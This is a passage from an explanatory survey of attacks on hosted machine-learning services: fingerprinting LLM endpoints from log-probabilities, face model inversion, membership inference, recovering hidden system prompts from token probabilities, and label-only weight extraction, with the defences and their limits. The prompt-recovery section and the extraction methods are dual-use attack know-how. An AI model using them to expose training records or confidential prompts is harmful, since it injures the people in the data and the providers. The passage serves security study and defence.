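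The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints (each a model served by a particular provider) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and which customers might expect to stay the same. None were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers had asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, but two declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody has confirmed that the method's alarms on live services were correct. The method also cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware.

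A signature based on the image is easy to forge, because anyone who has extracted the image can invent log-probabilities that fit it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) proposed a stricter test. Nearly all current models normalise the hidden state just before the final layer, which places it on a sphere in $h$ dimensions. The final layer stretches and rotates that sphere, so the logits lie on an ellipsoid, a curved surface inside the image. In tests on four open-weight models, each model's outputs were closer to its own ellipsoid than to any other by several orders of magnitude.

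To forge this signature by any known method, an attacker must work out the ellipsoid, which takes a number of outputs that grows with the square of the hidden size. At OpenAI's September 2025 prices, collecting them would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and over $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo. The calculation that follows is an even bigger obstacle. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipsoid of a model with a hidden size of 64, but extrapolated that recovering the ellipsoid of a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on their 64 processors. They suggested that providers could give their ellipsoids to a trusted third party, which could settle disputes over whether a model had produced a harmful output. However, no one has proved that faster forgery is impossible, and the scheme needs the log-probabilities, not just the text.

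### What twenty scores can show

Mapping the image takes thousands of queries, but a single reply can reveal the number format of a model's logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. A 16-bit format can represent only 65,536 values. Converting logits to log-probabilities shifts them all by the same amount, which hides the format, but an attacker can search for a shift that moves all 20 log-probabilities back onto representable values. The paper found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit format, which takes less memory.

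The scores also carry information about the model's input. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) proved that a full set of token probabilities determines the hidden state up to a linear transformation, which helps explain why log-probabilities can be used to reconstruct hidden prompts. In *What do your logits know?* (2026), small classifiers trained on just the top 20 logits predicted many attributes of the input that the query was not about, with better than chance accuracy.

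### Which services still return them

Most language models still have the property that made the 2024 attack possible, a vocabulary much larger than the hidden state. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes this as the common design. The main change is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI now mostly withhold log-probabilities for their leading models. OpenAI still lets developers request them on GPT-6 Sol, as well as on its cheaper models, if they turn off reasoning.

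Access to log-probabilities can also be unreliable where a provider appears to allow it. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 gave a server error when asked for more than one. A developer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, so at least some of these errors look like faults rather than policy.

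Log-probabilities were still fairly common in late 2025. Chauvin and colleagues tested every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that responded, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, including all the available models from xAI, the maker of Grok, and many open-weight models such as Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek. An open-weight model's final layer is already public, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting it. Customers can still use the scores to check that a host is running the version it advertises, by comparing them with the published model's scores.

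## What can scores reveal about training data and hidden prompts?

An outsider can use scores to reconstruct private training data or a hidden prompt (model inversion), or to check whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference).

### Searching for a face

The earliest form of inversion was trial and error. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues attacked a model that recommends doses of the drug warfarin. The attacker knew a patient's dose and most of their other details, tried each possible value of a genetic marker, and kept the one that best fit the dose, allowing for how common each value was. This only works when the secret has a few possible values, so it can't recover even a small photograph, which has thousands of pixels, each with many possible shades.

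Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015), in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, replaced trial and error with a search guided by scores. Suppose a face-recognition service returns a score for every person it knows. The attacker has a name and looks for the image $x$ that gets the highest score for that name:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x f_{\text{name}}(x)$$

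The search starts from a blank image. At each step, the attacker works out how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would change the score, then adjusts all the pixels to raise it. With only a label, the attacker could rarely tell which way to adjust them.

The researchers tested this on classifiers trained to recognise 40 people from seven black-and-white photographs of each. They showed paid workers each reconstruction beside five photographs and asked which one, if any, showed the same person. For the simplest of the three classifiers, workers answered correctly 75% of the time, and when the person was among the five, they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct just under 20% of the time. The two classifiers with hidden layers produced blurrier faces, but workers still did at least twice as well as chance.

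In these tests the attacker had the model's parameters and could calculate the effect of each pixel directly. An outsider who can only send queries has to estimate these effects by changing one pixel slightly at a time, which takes about 20,600 queries per step for images of this size. That was practical for the simplest classifier, but reconstructing a single face from either of the others would have taken 50 to 80 days.

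Extracting the model first takes far fewer queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied the simplest face classifier with 41,216 queries, then ran the search on their copy without querying the service again. They recovered all 40 faces, which looked the same as those recovered from the original model. Forty separate searches through the service would have taken around 800,000 queries.

### A portrait or a record?

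Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, pointed out that inversion produces a blend of features from many training images, not an actual training record. This is because the search finds whatever the model associates most strongly with a category. If the category holds seven photographs of one man, the blend looks like him, but a category of thousands of dogs produces a generic dog, which exposes nobody.

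They also questioned whether inversion always counts as a leak. If a model has learned that a visible trait often accompanies a genetic disorder, anyone can apply that rule to a stranger whose data the model never used. Every accurate model permits such inferences. However, Fredrikson and colleagues had found a risk specific to people in the training data when they attacked two survey-based decision trees on BigML, which published the number of training records that followed each path through a downloadable tree. Using those counts, the attack inferred answers to intimate questions with no false positives for people in the training data, but it was much less precise for everyone else.

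Deeper networks raised a different problem. Searching pixel by pixel for the highest score gives unrealistic images, and according to *The Secret Revealer* (2020), earlier attempts on even simple neural networks had produced nothing convincing. Its solution was to add a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a realistic picture. The attacker trains the generator on public photographs of other people, then searches for the best $z$ instead of the best pixels. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives the general form of these attacks:

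$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; L_{\text{id}}(T(G(z)), c) + \gamma\, L_{\text{prior}}(z; G)$$

Here $G(z)$ is the generated picture and $T$ is the model under attack. The first term is small when $T$ gives the picture a high confidence score for category $c$, the second is small when the picture looks realistic, and $\gamma$ sets their relative weight. In one widely used version, the attacker samples many random values of $z$, keeps those with the highest scores, improves them with this formula and uses the scores again to choose the final pictures.

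The generator makes inverted images sharper, but it does not recover training records, because it fills in whatever the scores leave open with details learned from other people's photographs. A good result shows roughly what the person looks like without reproducing any particular picture. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) describes some later attacks that retrain the generator on their own reconstructions to bring it closer to the private data. Researchers have built versions for attackers who have the whole model, only its scores, or only its predicted labels. *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (2025) reports that similar searches also work on systems that compare two faces and return a similarity score.

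### Models that contain their training data

For one type of model, extraction alone can recover real records. Kernel logistic regression classifies an input by comparing it with stored examples called representers, which are training records. The logit for category $i$ is

$$z_i(x) = \sum_{r=1}^{s} \alpha_{i,r}\, K(x, x_r) + \beta_i$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_s$ are the representers, $K$ measures how similar the input is to each one, and the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values are ordinary weights. The representers are among the model's parameters, so an attacker who solves for the parameters also solves for the training records.

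Tramèr and colleagues built such a model from 20 images of handwritten digits. It had 1,490 unknowns, including 1,280 pixels in the stored images. They solved for all of them with 5,000 queries, using the method that had worked on small neural networks. The recovered images clearly matched individual training digits. The attackers knew how many images the model held, but overestimating the number would also have worked, because the extra representers can have zero weight.

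They then attacked a model that stored all 1,257 of its training images, using a copy that could store only ten. This time the recovered images resembled the average digit in each category. None of the services they surveyed offered this type of model, kernel logistic regression, so the result shows a risk in the model's design but not a leak from a real product.

### Membership inference with shadow models

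Membership inference works because models tend to be more confident about their training examples than about new ones, especially if they overfit by learning quirks of those examples that do not hold more widely. But an attacker who sees a score of 0.97 cannot tell whether the record was in the training data or was easy to classify.

Shokri and colleagues dealt with this by training shadow models, which imitate the target but have training data that the attacker knows. The attacker trains several on similar data, ideally through the same commercial service, then gives each one some records it was trained on and some it wasn't. The attacker labels the resulting large collection of score lists "in" or "out", trains a classifier to tell the two apart, and gives it the target's scores for the record in question.

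An attacker without a sample of the private data can start with a random record, change it repeatedly and keep the changes that raise the target's score for some category. Records that reach a high score should resemble the target's training data and can be used to train the shadow models.

Shokri and colleagues tested the attack on shopping-habit models they had trained on 10,000 retail records using Google's and Amazon's default settings. Its median accuracy was 94% on Google's models and 74% on Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy on Google's models was still 90% when the shadow models were trained only on synthetic data. The attack's accuracy exceeded 70% on a model trained on Texas hospital records. Google gave its customers no way to reduce overfitting.

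### Why rare false alarms matter

Average accuracy can make a membership attack look more dangerous than it is. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 patients from a city of a million, and an attacker tests every resident. With a false positive rate of 1%, the attack wrongly flags about 10,000 people, so even if it also finds every patient, about ten out of eleven people it flags were not in the training data. With a false positive rate of 0.001%, it wrongly flags about ten people, so even if it finds only 2% of the patients, about two-thirds of the people it flags were in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argues for judging attacks by their true positive rate at a very low false positive rate.

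One attack uses loss, the negative logarithm of the score for the correct category, and labels a record a member of the training set if its loss is low. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it was right about 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership labels should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. It was good at spotting non-members, since a very high loss almost never belongs to a training image, but identifying non-members does little harm to anyone's privacy.

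Loss fails because some records are easy whether or not the model has trained on them. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, corrects for this one record at a time. The attacker trains many shadow models, half with the record and half without, and notes the score $p$ that each gives to the correct category. Converting it to log-odds, $\phi = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, makes the values in each half roughly follow a bell curve. The attacker then compares how well the two curves explain the target's own value:

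$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{target}};\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

Here $\mathcal{N}$ is the height of a bell curve with the given mean and variance. A large $\Lambda$ means the target behaves like a model trained on the record. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a likelihood ratio is the best possible test at any given false positive rate if the two curves are correct.

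In a hypothetical example, the target model assigns the same loss of 0.10 to two photographs of dogs, and the log-odds have a standard deviation of 1 throughout.

| | Ordinary photograph | Unusual photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Target's loss (log-odds) | 0.10 (2.25) | 0.10 (2.25) |
| Typical loss with the photograph in training (log-odds) | 0.08 (2.49) | 0.10 (2.25) |
| Typical loss without it (log-odds) | 0.10 (2.25) | 1.00 (−0.54) |
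| Likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ | 0.97 | 49 |

A loss threshold would treat the two photographs identically, but their likelihood ratios differ. A low loss is almost no evidence that the model trained on the ordinary photograph, because any model would recognise it. The unusual one is 49 times as likely to get such a low loss from a model that trained on it as from one that didn't. Even a ratio of 49 may be too weak to support an accusation, because if only one candidate in a thousand is a member, it raises the probability of membership to only about 5%.

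Carlini and colleagues compared LiRA with earlier attacks on CIFAR-10, using 256 shadow models.

| Attack | Average accuracy | Members found at 0.1% false positives | Members found at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shadow models, as in Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Earlier attack that targets outliers | 53.5% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
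| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% | 2.2% |

The outlier attack has the lowest average accuracy of the four but is the second best at a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, LiRA found 27.6% of members on CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 categories.

The attack takes a lot of computing but is practical for small models. Each CIFAR-10 shadow model took about six minutes to train, so 256 of them would take roughly a day. Attackers can also train all the shadow models in advance, without the record in question, and lose only a little power. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) suggests a way for providers to assess their own risk that takes less computing. LiRA's success closely follows the ratio between a model's test loss and its training loss, which the provider can measure without running an attack.

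### The dispute over language models

Membership inference is harder on large language models. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) proposed two reasons. These models are trained on enormous collections, often with only one pass over each text, so a single document may leave little trace. Much text is also repeated or quoted elsewhere, which makes members harder to distinguish from non-members.

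Some researchers nevertheless reported strong results, and much of the dispute is about how they tested their attacks. The public benchmark WikiMIA, for example, used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on this test by recognising recent events or changes in style. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a classifier that only counted words, without using the language model, found 94.7% of the members with 5% false positives, far better than the best real attack. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) concluded that researchers should probably discard such data sets, and *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere* (2024) found the same flaw in all six it examined.

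Wang and colleagues built a cleaner test from the order in which a model reads its training data. They took a copy of the model saved partway through training and used text it had already read as members and text it had not yet read as non-members. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the two sets should differ only by chance, and word-based classifiers could not tell them apart. Six published attacks on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters also could not tell them apart, with AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5.

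Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, got somewhat better results on OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where possible, by date and quality. Two of the 18 attacks tied for the best average AUC, 0.68. One of them is among the simplest, and compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than web pages, and results stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion parameters. Deliberately mismatching the two groups moved AUCs by up to 0.42, enough to make a useless attack look excellent.

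These attacks mostly do without shadow models, which take a lot of computation to train at this scale. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested whether this might explain the attacks' weak results. They trained more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and one billion parameters and ran LiRA on them. LiRA beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions. It did much better when a 140-million-parameter model was trained with ten passes over the same data, with the AUC rising from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

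Membership in the training data was also a poor predictor of what an attacker can get a model to recite. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members, 713 were. An attacker would need more than 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of making the model reproduce even the easiest of these.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran the closest thing yet to a controlled trial. They repeated a 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2 1B's official training with new documents mixed in. They flipped a coin to choose which document from each of 7,814 matched pairs to include. They used the official model, trained on otherwise identical data, to see how the model would have behaved without the new documents. Even with this ideal comparison, which no real attacker has, the main test identified only 3.8% of the included documents at a 1%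 false positive rate, and a refined version identified 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4%. Attacks with no comparison model performed close to chance.

The same faint signal becomes strong evidence when it is combined across many documents. Thirteen matched pairs gave an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. An investigator who had only the public version of the model from before this stage needed 87 pairs. Repeated documents were also far easier to detect, and most could be detected individually once they had somewhere between four and eight copies. A publisher checking thousands of articles therefore has a better chance of finding out whether a model trained on them than a person checking one letter.

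A publisher who wants to use such a test in court faces a further difficulty. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that nobody can establish an attack's false positive rate without knowing how the model would have behaved had it never seen the data. Banaei and colleagues could find this out because they controlled the training, but outsiders testing a commercial model cannot. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) argues that accuracy and AUC still mislead people about what language models have memorised, and calls for a standard benchmark with several measures.

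### Recovering a hidden prompt

Many companies put confidential instructions before each user's message, and the model's probabilities for the next token depend on both. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) showed that replacing one word in a passage with a synonym still changed these probabilities many words later, mainly for tokens the model was very unlikely to choose.

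If a model answers "Bogota", a reader can guess that the question was about Colombia's capital, but not how the user worded it. The full list of probabilities, 32,000 numbers for Llama 2, can differ between wordings that lead to the same answer. Morris and colleagues collected 2.33 million prompts, recorded the probabilities that followed each one, and trained a second, smaller language model to reconstruct each prompt from its probabilities. Because this second model was built for text, they cut each list into 42 pieces and converted each piece into the equivalent of a word.

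On unseen prompts, this inverter recovered 27% exactly from Llama 2 7B and 23% from the chat version. Many of its other reconstructions were close. For example, a question about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize came back as a question about J. D. Salinger and the Pulitzer. An inverter trained on the chat model's text instead of its probabilities recovered no prompts exactly. The best of 20 written requests to reveal the prompt recovered 36.5% exactly from the base model, more than inversion did, but none of the 20 recovered any exactly from the chat model.

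The attack needs nearly the whole list of probabilities. It performed poorly with only the most likely tokens, so the 20 that OpenAI returns would not be enough by themselves. If the service offers logit bias, an attacker could use it to recover the rest by the method described earlier. An inverter trained on one model also lost much of its accuracy on a larger model from the same family.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* improved on this by reading the probabilities at many points in the answer instead of only at the first token. Models tend to echo or paraphrase their prompts, so the probabilities at later tokens reveal prompt words that those at the first token do not. This raised exact recovery on Llama 2 Chat from 23% to 51%. On programming prompts unlike those in the inverter's training data, it recovered 60%, versus 17% for the best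 earlier method. On the newer Llama 3 Instruct, it recovered about a third of ordinary prompts.

System messages, the hidden instructions that companies most want to protect, were much harder to recover. On two collections of them, the overlap between the real and recovered words scored 38 and 34 out of 100, compared with 89 for ordinary prompts. Training the inverter on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44, enough to reveal the subject of the instructions but seldom their wording. Removing logit bias blocks this attack, and the leading services now mostly withhold log-probabilities as well. The risk is therefore greatest where a company runs an open-weight model with secret instructions and still gives users both logit bias and log-probabilities.

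## How much protection comes from returning less detail?

A provider can gradually reduce the detail in its answers. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al., 2024) lists five levels that researchers commonly use: all the logits, a score for every category, scores for the top few categories, the top label with its score, and the label alone.

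The number of possible answers limits how much one query can reveal. A yes-or-no label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A score with two decimals has about 100 possible values, or 6.6 bits, and a score with five decimals has about 100,000, or 16.6 bits. In the earlier logistic regression, with weights (2, −1) and constant 0.5, an attacker might know only that each of the three parameters lies between −8 and 8, and want each one to the nearest 0.001. There are then 16,000 possibilities per parameter, or about 42 bits for all three, so the attacker needs at least 42 labels, seven two-decimal scores or three five-decimal scores. Real attacks usually need more, but the differences between these minimums are small enough that a determined attacker could send the extra queries.

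### Rounding the scores

The three scores from the earlier example become 0.62, 0.92 and 0.38 when rounded to two decimals. Solving the same equations with these scores gives weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and a constant of 0.49. Each is about 2% too small, and the copy would still assign the same label to nearly every input. Even rounding to one decimal gives weights of 1.79 and −0.81.

An attacker can also reduce the information lost to rounding by choosing inputs that score near 0.50. A displayed score of 0.50 means that the log-odds lie between −0.02 and 0.02, whereas 0.99 could mean anything from 4.2 to 5.3. Alternatively, the attacker can search for the input at which the displayed score changes from 0.62 to 0.63, using repeated halving to locate it as precisely as they like. The true score at that input is 0.625.

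Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding confidence scores in 2016. Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to equation-solving attacks on softmax models (logistic regressions with several classes). BigML already rounded to five decimals, while Amazon returned 16 significant digits. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than the best attack that used only class labels.

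Rounding protected decision trees more because the attack on them uses each score to identify a leaf, and rounding gives more leaves the same score. On four of the six classification trees tested, rounding to three or four decimals severely weakened the attack. The other two needed rounding to two decimals. Rounding the confidence scores did not protect two trees that predicted numbers, such as a price, because each leaf gave a different prediction.

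Rounding a score to two decimals changes it by at most 0.005, which most honest users would never notice, but users who deal with rare events would. If one payment has a 0.1% risk of fraud and another has 0.4%, a bank would see 0.00 for both, although the second is four times as likely to be fraudulent.

Rounding has a stronger effect on attacks that recover a neural network's exact weights, because they measure extremely small changes in the output. *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, an MIT class project by Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja, tested rounding against a 2020 attack of this kind. The attack succeeded on eight of nine small networks without rounding, but failed on all nine when the service rounded its outputs to steps of about 0.0000000005.

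The students then designed an attack that accounts for rounding. It moves the input as far as it can without switching any unit on or off, then counts how many rounding steps the output passes through. A count of 64 gives the slope to within about 1.5%. They tried the attack on six networks, each with one hidden layer of 10 or 20 units.

| Size of rounding step | Networks copied |
|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 6 of 6 |
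| 0.000008 | 5 of 6 |
| 0.00003 | 1 of 6 |

At the coarsest of these settings, the average output was off by only about five parts per million, so users still lost little accuracy. But the networks were tiny, and in a preliminary test, extraction succeeded on a network with two hidden layers even with output steps of 0.008. The criterion for success was also loose, since a copy counted if its average error was under 50%. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) concludes that limiting precision does not generally prevent exact extraction, partly because other attacks need only labels.

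### Copying a model from its labels

An attacker who sees only labels looks for the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the label changes. In the example model, the boundary is the line $2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5 = 0$. The attacker holds $x_2$ at 0, finds one value of $x_1$ that gives "yes" and another that gives "no", and repeatedly tests the midpoint between the closest "yes" and "no" values. Each answer halves the gap, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold. This search finds that the label changes at $x_1 = -0.25$. A second search, with $x_1$ held at 0, finds a change at $x_2 = 0.5$.

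These two points fix the ratio of the parameters, $w_1 : w_2 : b = 2 : -1 : 0.5$, and any label shows which side is "yes". No number of labels can fix the scale, because doubling all three parameters leaves every label unchanged. The attacker can therefore predict every label but not the confidence scores. For the input (1, 1), the original model's score is 0.82 and the doubled model's is 0.95.

Tramèr and colleagues ran this type of search on the two-class models they had already copied using confidence scores. It took 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as equation solving. They also tried adaptive retraining, in which the attacker trains a rough copy, queries the inputs it classifies with the least confidence, and retrains it. After 827 queries on average, the copy's predictions matched the original's on more than 99% of inputs.

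Copying a softmax model took about 100 times as many queries when the service returned only labels as when it returned scores. The largest softmax model, which classified handwritten digits, took 65,000 queries to copy from labels. At Amazon's price and speed at the time, that would have cost $6.50 and taken just under two hours, compared with seven cents and 70 seconds for the attack that used scores. Copying small neural networks from labels took 108,200 queries on average, and the copies agreed with the originals on 99.16% of test data and 98.24% of random inputs. For models of this size, removing the scores made copying slower and easier to notice, but it remained inexpensive.

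Returning only a label hurts honest users more than rounding the confidence scores does. Without scores, a clinic cannot put its most urgent cases first, and a bank cannot set its own threshold for blocking a payment.

### Recovering exact weights from labels

Exact copies of neural networks are much harder to make without confidence scores. In *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) noted that several earlier papers had described returning only labels as a defence against exact extraction. Their attack was the first to work without scores, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of units, and the networks they copied had at most four hidden units.

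Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues found an attack that avoids the exponential growth. An attacker who sees only labels cannot observe the logits bend when a unit switches on or off, but the decision boundary also bends at those points, because it consists of flat pieces that meet at an angle there. The attacker walks along one piece until its direction changes, measures the angles on both sides, and collects many such bends for each unit. Together, these bends determine the unit's weights except for their sign, which the attacker needs further walks to find.

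The researchers applied this to a network with 832 hidden units and 935,370 parameters, but only as a proof of concept. They used the network's internals to speed up the search for bends and to decide which bends belonged to the same unit, a step they estimated would otherwise take weeks. For each layer, they also assumed that the attacker had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly.

Two teams did without those shortcuts in 2026, but on much smaller networks. Chen, Tang and colleagues, in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, sped up the sorting of bends and recovered individual layers. Ito and colleagues recovered whole trained networks, except for units that were rarely or never active.

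| Network | Part recovered | Label-only queries |
|---|---|---|
| Four hidden layers of 64 units | First layer, except signs | 21 million |
| Same | Second layer, except signs | 1.8 billion |
| Same | 26 of 64 units in the third layer, except signs | 4.9 billion |
| LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network | Both convolutional layers | 2.1 billion |
| Four hidden layers of 16 units | Nearly everything | 5.3 billion |
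| Six hidden layers of 16 units | Nearly everything | 106 billion |

At Amazon's 2016 price of $0.0001 a query, the last two would cost about $530,000 and $10.6 million, for networks with roughly 14,000 parameters each. An earlier attack on LeNet-5 that used full logits took 164 million queries, so hiding the logits increased the number of queries needed for the exact attack about 13-fold. Almost anyone who wanted the network's answers rather than its weights would train a substitute instead.

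Deeper networks are also harder to attack this way. According to *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a single unit that is almost always on can halt the attack, because the attacker has to see it switch between on and off, which becomes exponentially harder as networks get deeper. The paper proposes recovering such units from the behaviour of the next layer instead. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) points out that exact attacks typically need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, so they don't apply to the larger 16-bit image models it studied.

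Keeping the network's design secret adds little protection, at least for small image classifiers. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) recovered the exact layout of every network they tested, from either logits or labels. They inferred the layout from the pattern of zeros and repeated values in the weights, using queries that an attacker has to send anyway to recover the parameters.

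### Membership inference without scores

The simplest label-only test for membership is to guess that a record was in the training data whenever the model labels it correctly. If a model is right on all its training records and on 80% of new ones, this test finds every member but wrongly flags 80% of non-members.

A better test measures how far a record lies from the decision boundary. For a linear model, this distance is the absolute value of the log-odds divided by the length of the weight vector. In the example model, the weight vector has length $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.24. The input (1, 0), with log-odds of 2.5, lies 1.12 from the boundary, and (0, 1), with log-odds of −0.5, lies 0.22 from it. Someone who measures this distance therefore learns the model's confidence, up to a constant factor, without seeing a score.

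*Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) extended this idea to deep networks. The attacker starts from a random input that the model labels differently from the record, then moves along the boundary between the two labels to get as close to the record as possible. If the final distance exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) found that training records typically lie farther from the boundary than other records, so it takes a larger change to alter their labels. In a variant that needs fewer queries, the attacker makes altered copies of the record, such as shifted or rotated versions of a picture, and checks how many keep the same label.

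A record's distance from the decision boundary can be hard to measure. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that a widely used search missed the nearest boundary point for more than half of the records. The result depended so much on the random starting image that the search could lead an attacker to judge the same record a member in one attempt and a non-member in the next. The paper's own attack searches towards every other category, takes the shortest distance it finds, and compares it with the distances of neighbouring points. On two standard small-image datasets, it beat earlier label-only attacks, especially at low false positive rates.

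Low false positive rates matter most when members are rare, and label-only attacks have been weakest at these rates. *OSLO* (2024) describes existing label-only attacks as needing many queries and finding few members at these rates, and proposes an attack that sends only one query per record. Hiding scores therefore protects individual records more than its effect on average attack accuracy would suggest, but it does not guarantee protection against a better attack.

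### Noisy and deliberately altered scores

A provider can make scores less reliable instead of removing them. Random noise drawn independently for each query is a weak defence because an attacker can average it away. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, averaging the answers to 100 identical queries reduces it to 0.005. The provider can prevent this by always adding the same noise to the same input, but the attacker can then send many different inputs and fit a model to all the answers.

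More sophisticated defences alter the scores to counter a particular attack. MemGuard, published by Jia and colleagues in 2019, adds noise meant to make a membership classifier, such as the one trained on shadow models, produce wrong answers. It keeps the predicted label and limits the average change to the scores. Prediction poisoning, from the team that devised Knockoff Nets, targets model copying. An attacker trains a substitute by repeatedly adjusting its weights in the direction the scores indicate. The defence looks for scores, within a set distance of the true ones, that would turn those adjustments as far as possible from that direction. The provider doesn't know the attacker's network, so it estimates the effect on a stand-in.

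A defence that alters the scores but preserves the label can protect a model no better than returning no scores at all, because the attacker can ignore the scores and use only the labels. MemGuard does not move the decision boundary, so attacks that measure the distance to it work exactly as before. In the 2026 *Caliber* experiments, an attacker with 25,000 well-matched images copied the model as well with labels as with scores. Changing the scores could have helped in that case only if it also changed some labels, which would give honest customers wrong answers.

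Altered scores can also be worse for honest users than missing ones, because someone who receives only a label at least knows that the confidence is missing. Altering scores can break their calibration. Scores are calibrated if, for example, the model is right about 70% of the time in cases scored at 0.7. Suppose the service changes the scores for the earlier photograph from 0.66 dog, 0.24 wolf and 0.10 fox to 0.45 dog, 0.11 wolf and 0.44 fox. The label is still "dog", but a user who sends everything below 0.5 to a human checker would now pay for an unnecessary check. A user who combines the scores with other evidence would give fox far too much weight.

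### What differential privacy protects

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. It usually works by capping each record's influence during training and adding random noise. A training method $M$ satisfies it if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $S$ of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

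A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The definition limits the true positive rate of every membership attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, to $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attack can find at most about 0.27% of members, whereas LiRA found 8.4% on an ordinary image classifier. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing at that false positive rate, although real attacks may still do poorly.

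The guarantee covers the model's parameters as well as its answers, so it still holds after someone has copied the model. But it applies to single records, so if a face classifier is trained on seven photographs of each person, a guarantee of $\varepsilon$ per photograph weakens to $7\varepsilon$ per person.

None of this makes the model harder to copy. Tramèr and colleagues gave the example of a training method that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero. The resulting model is perfectly private because no training record affects it, yet an attacker can recover its parameters by solving equations. The same attack works on a useful private model, because its scores are still computed from its parameters by the same formula. They suggested applying the privacy definition to the parameters instead of the training records, so that an answer would barely distinguish between two similar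 models. They left open how to do this and how strong the protection would need to be.

Private training makes the model less accurate for honest users. Noise and the cap on each record's influence make it harder for the model to learn patterns that appear in only a few records, so predictions for unusual cases tend to suffer most. The provider can recalibrate the confidence scores to match the lower accuracy, but if it uses private records to do so, that step needs protection too.

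## What can be copied when a service returns only text?

Even if a service hides every confidence score, an outsider can use the text it returns to train a copy of its language model. The outsider sends the service many prompts, saves the answers, and trains another model to give the same answers to the same prompts. Researchers call the hosted model the teacher and the copy the student.

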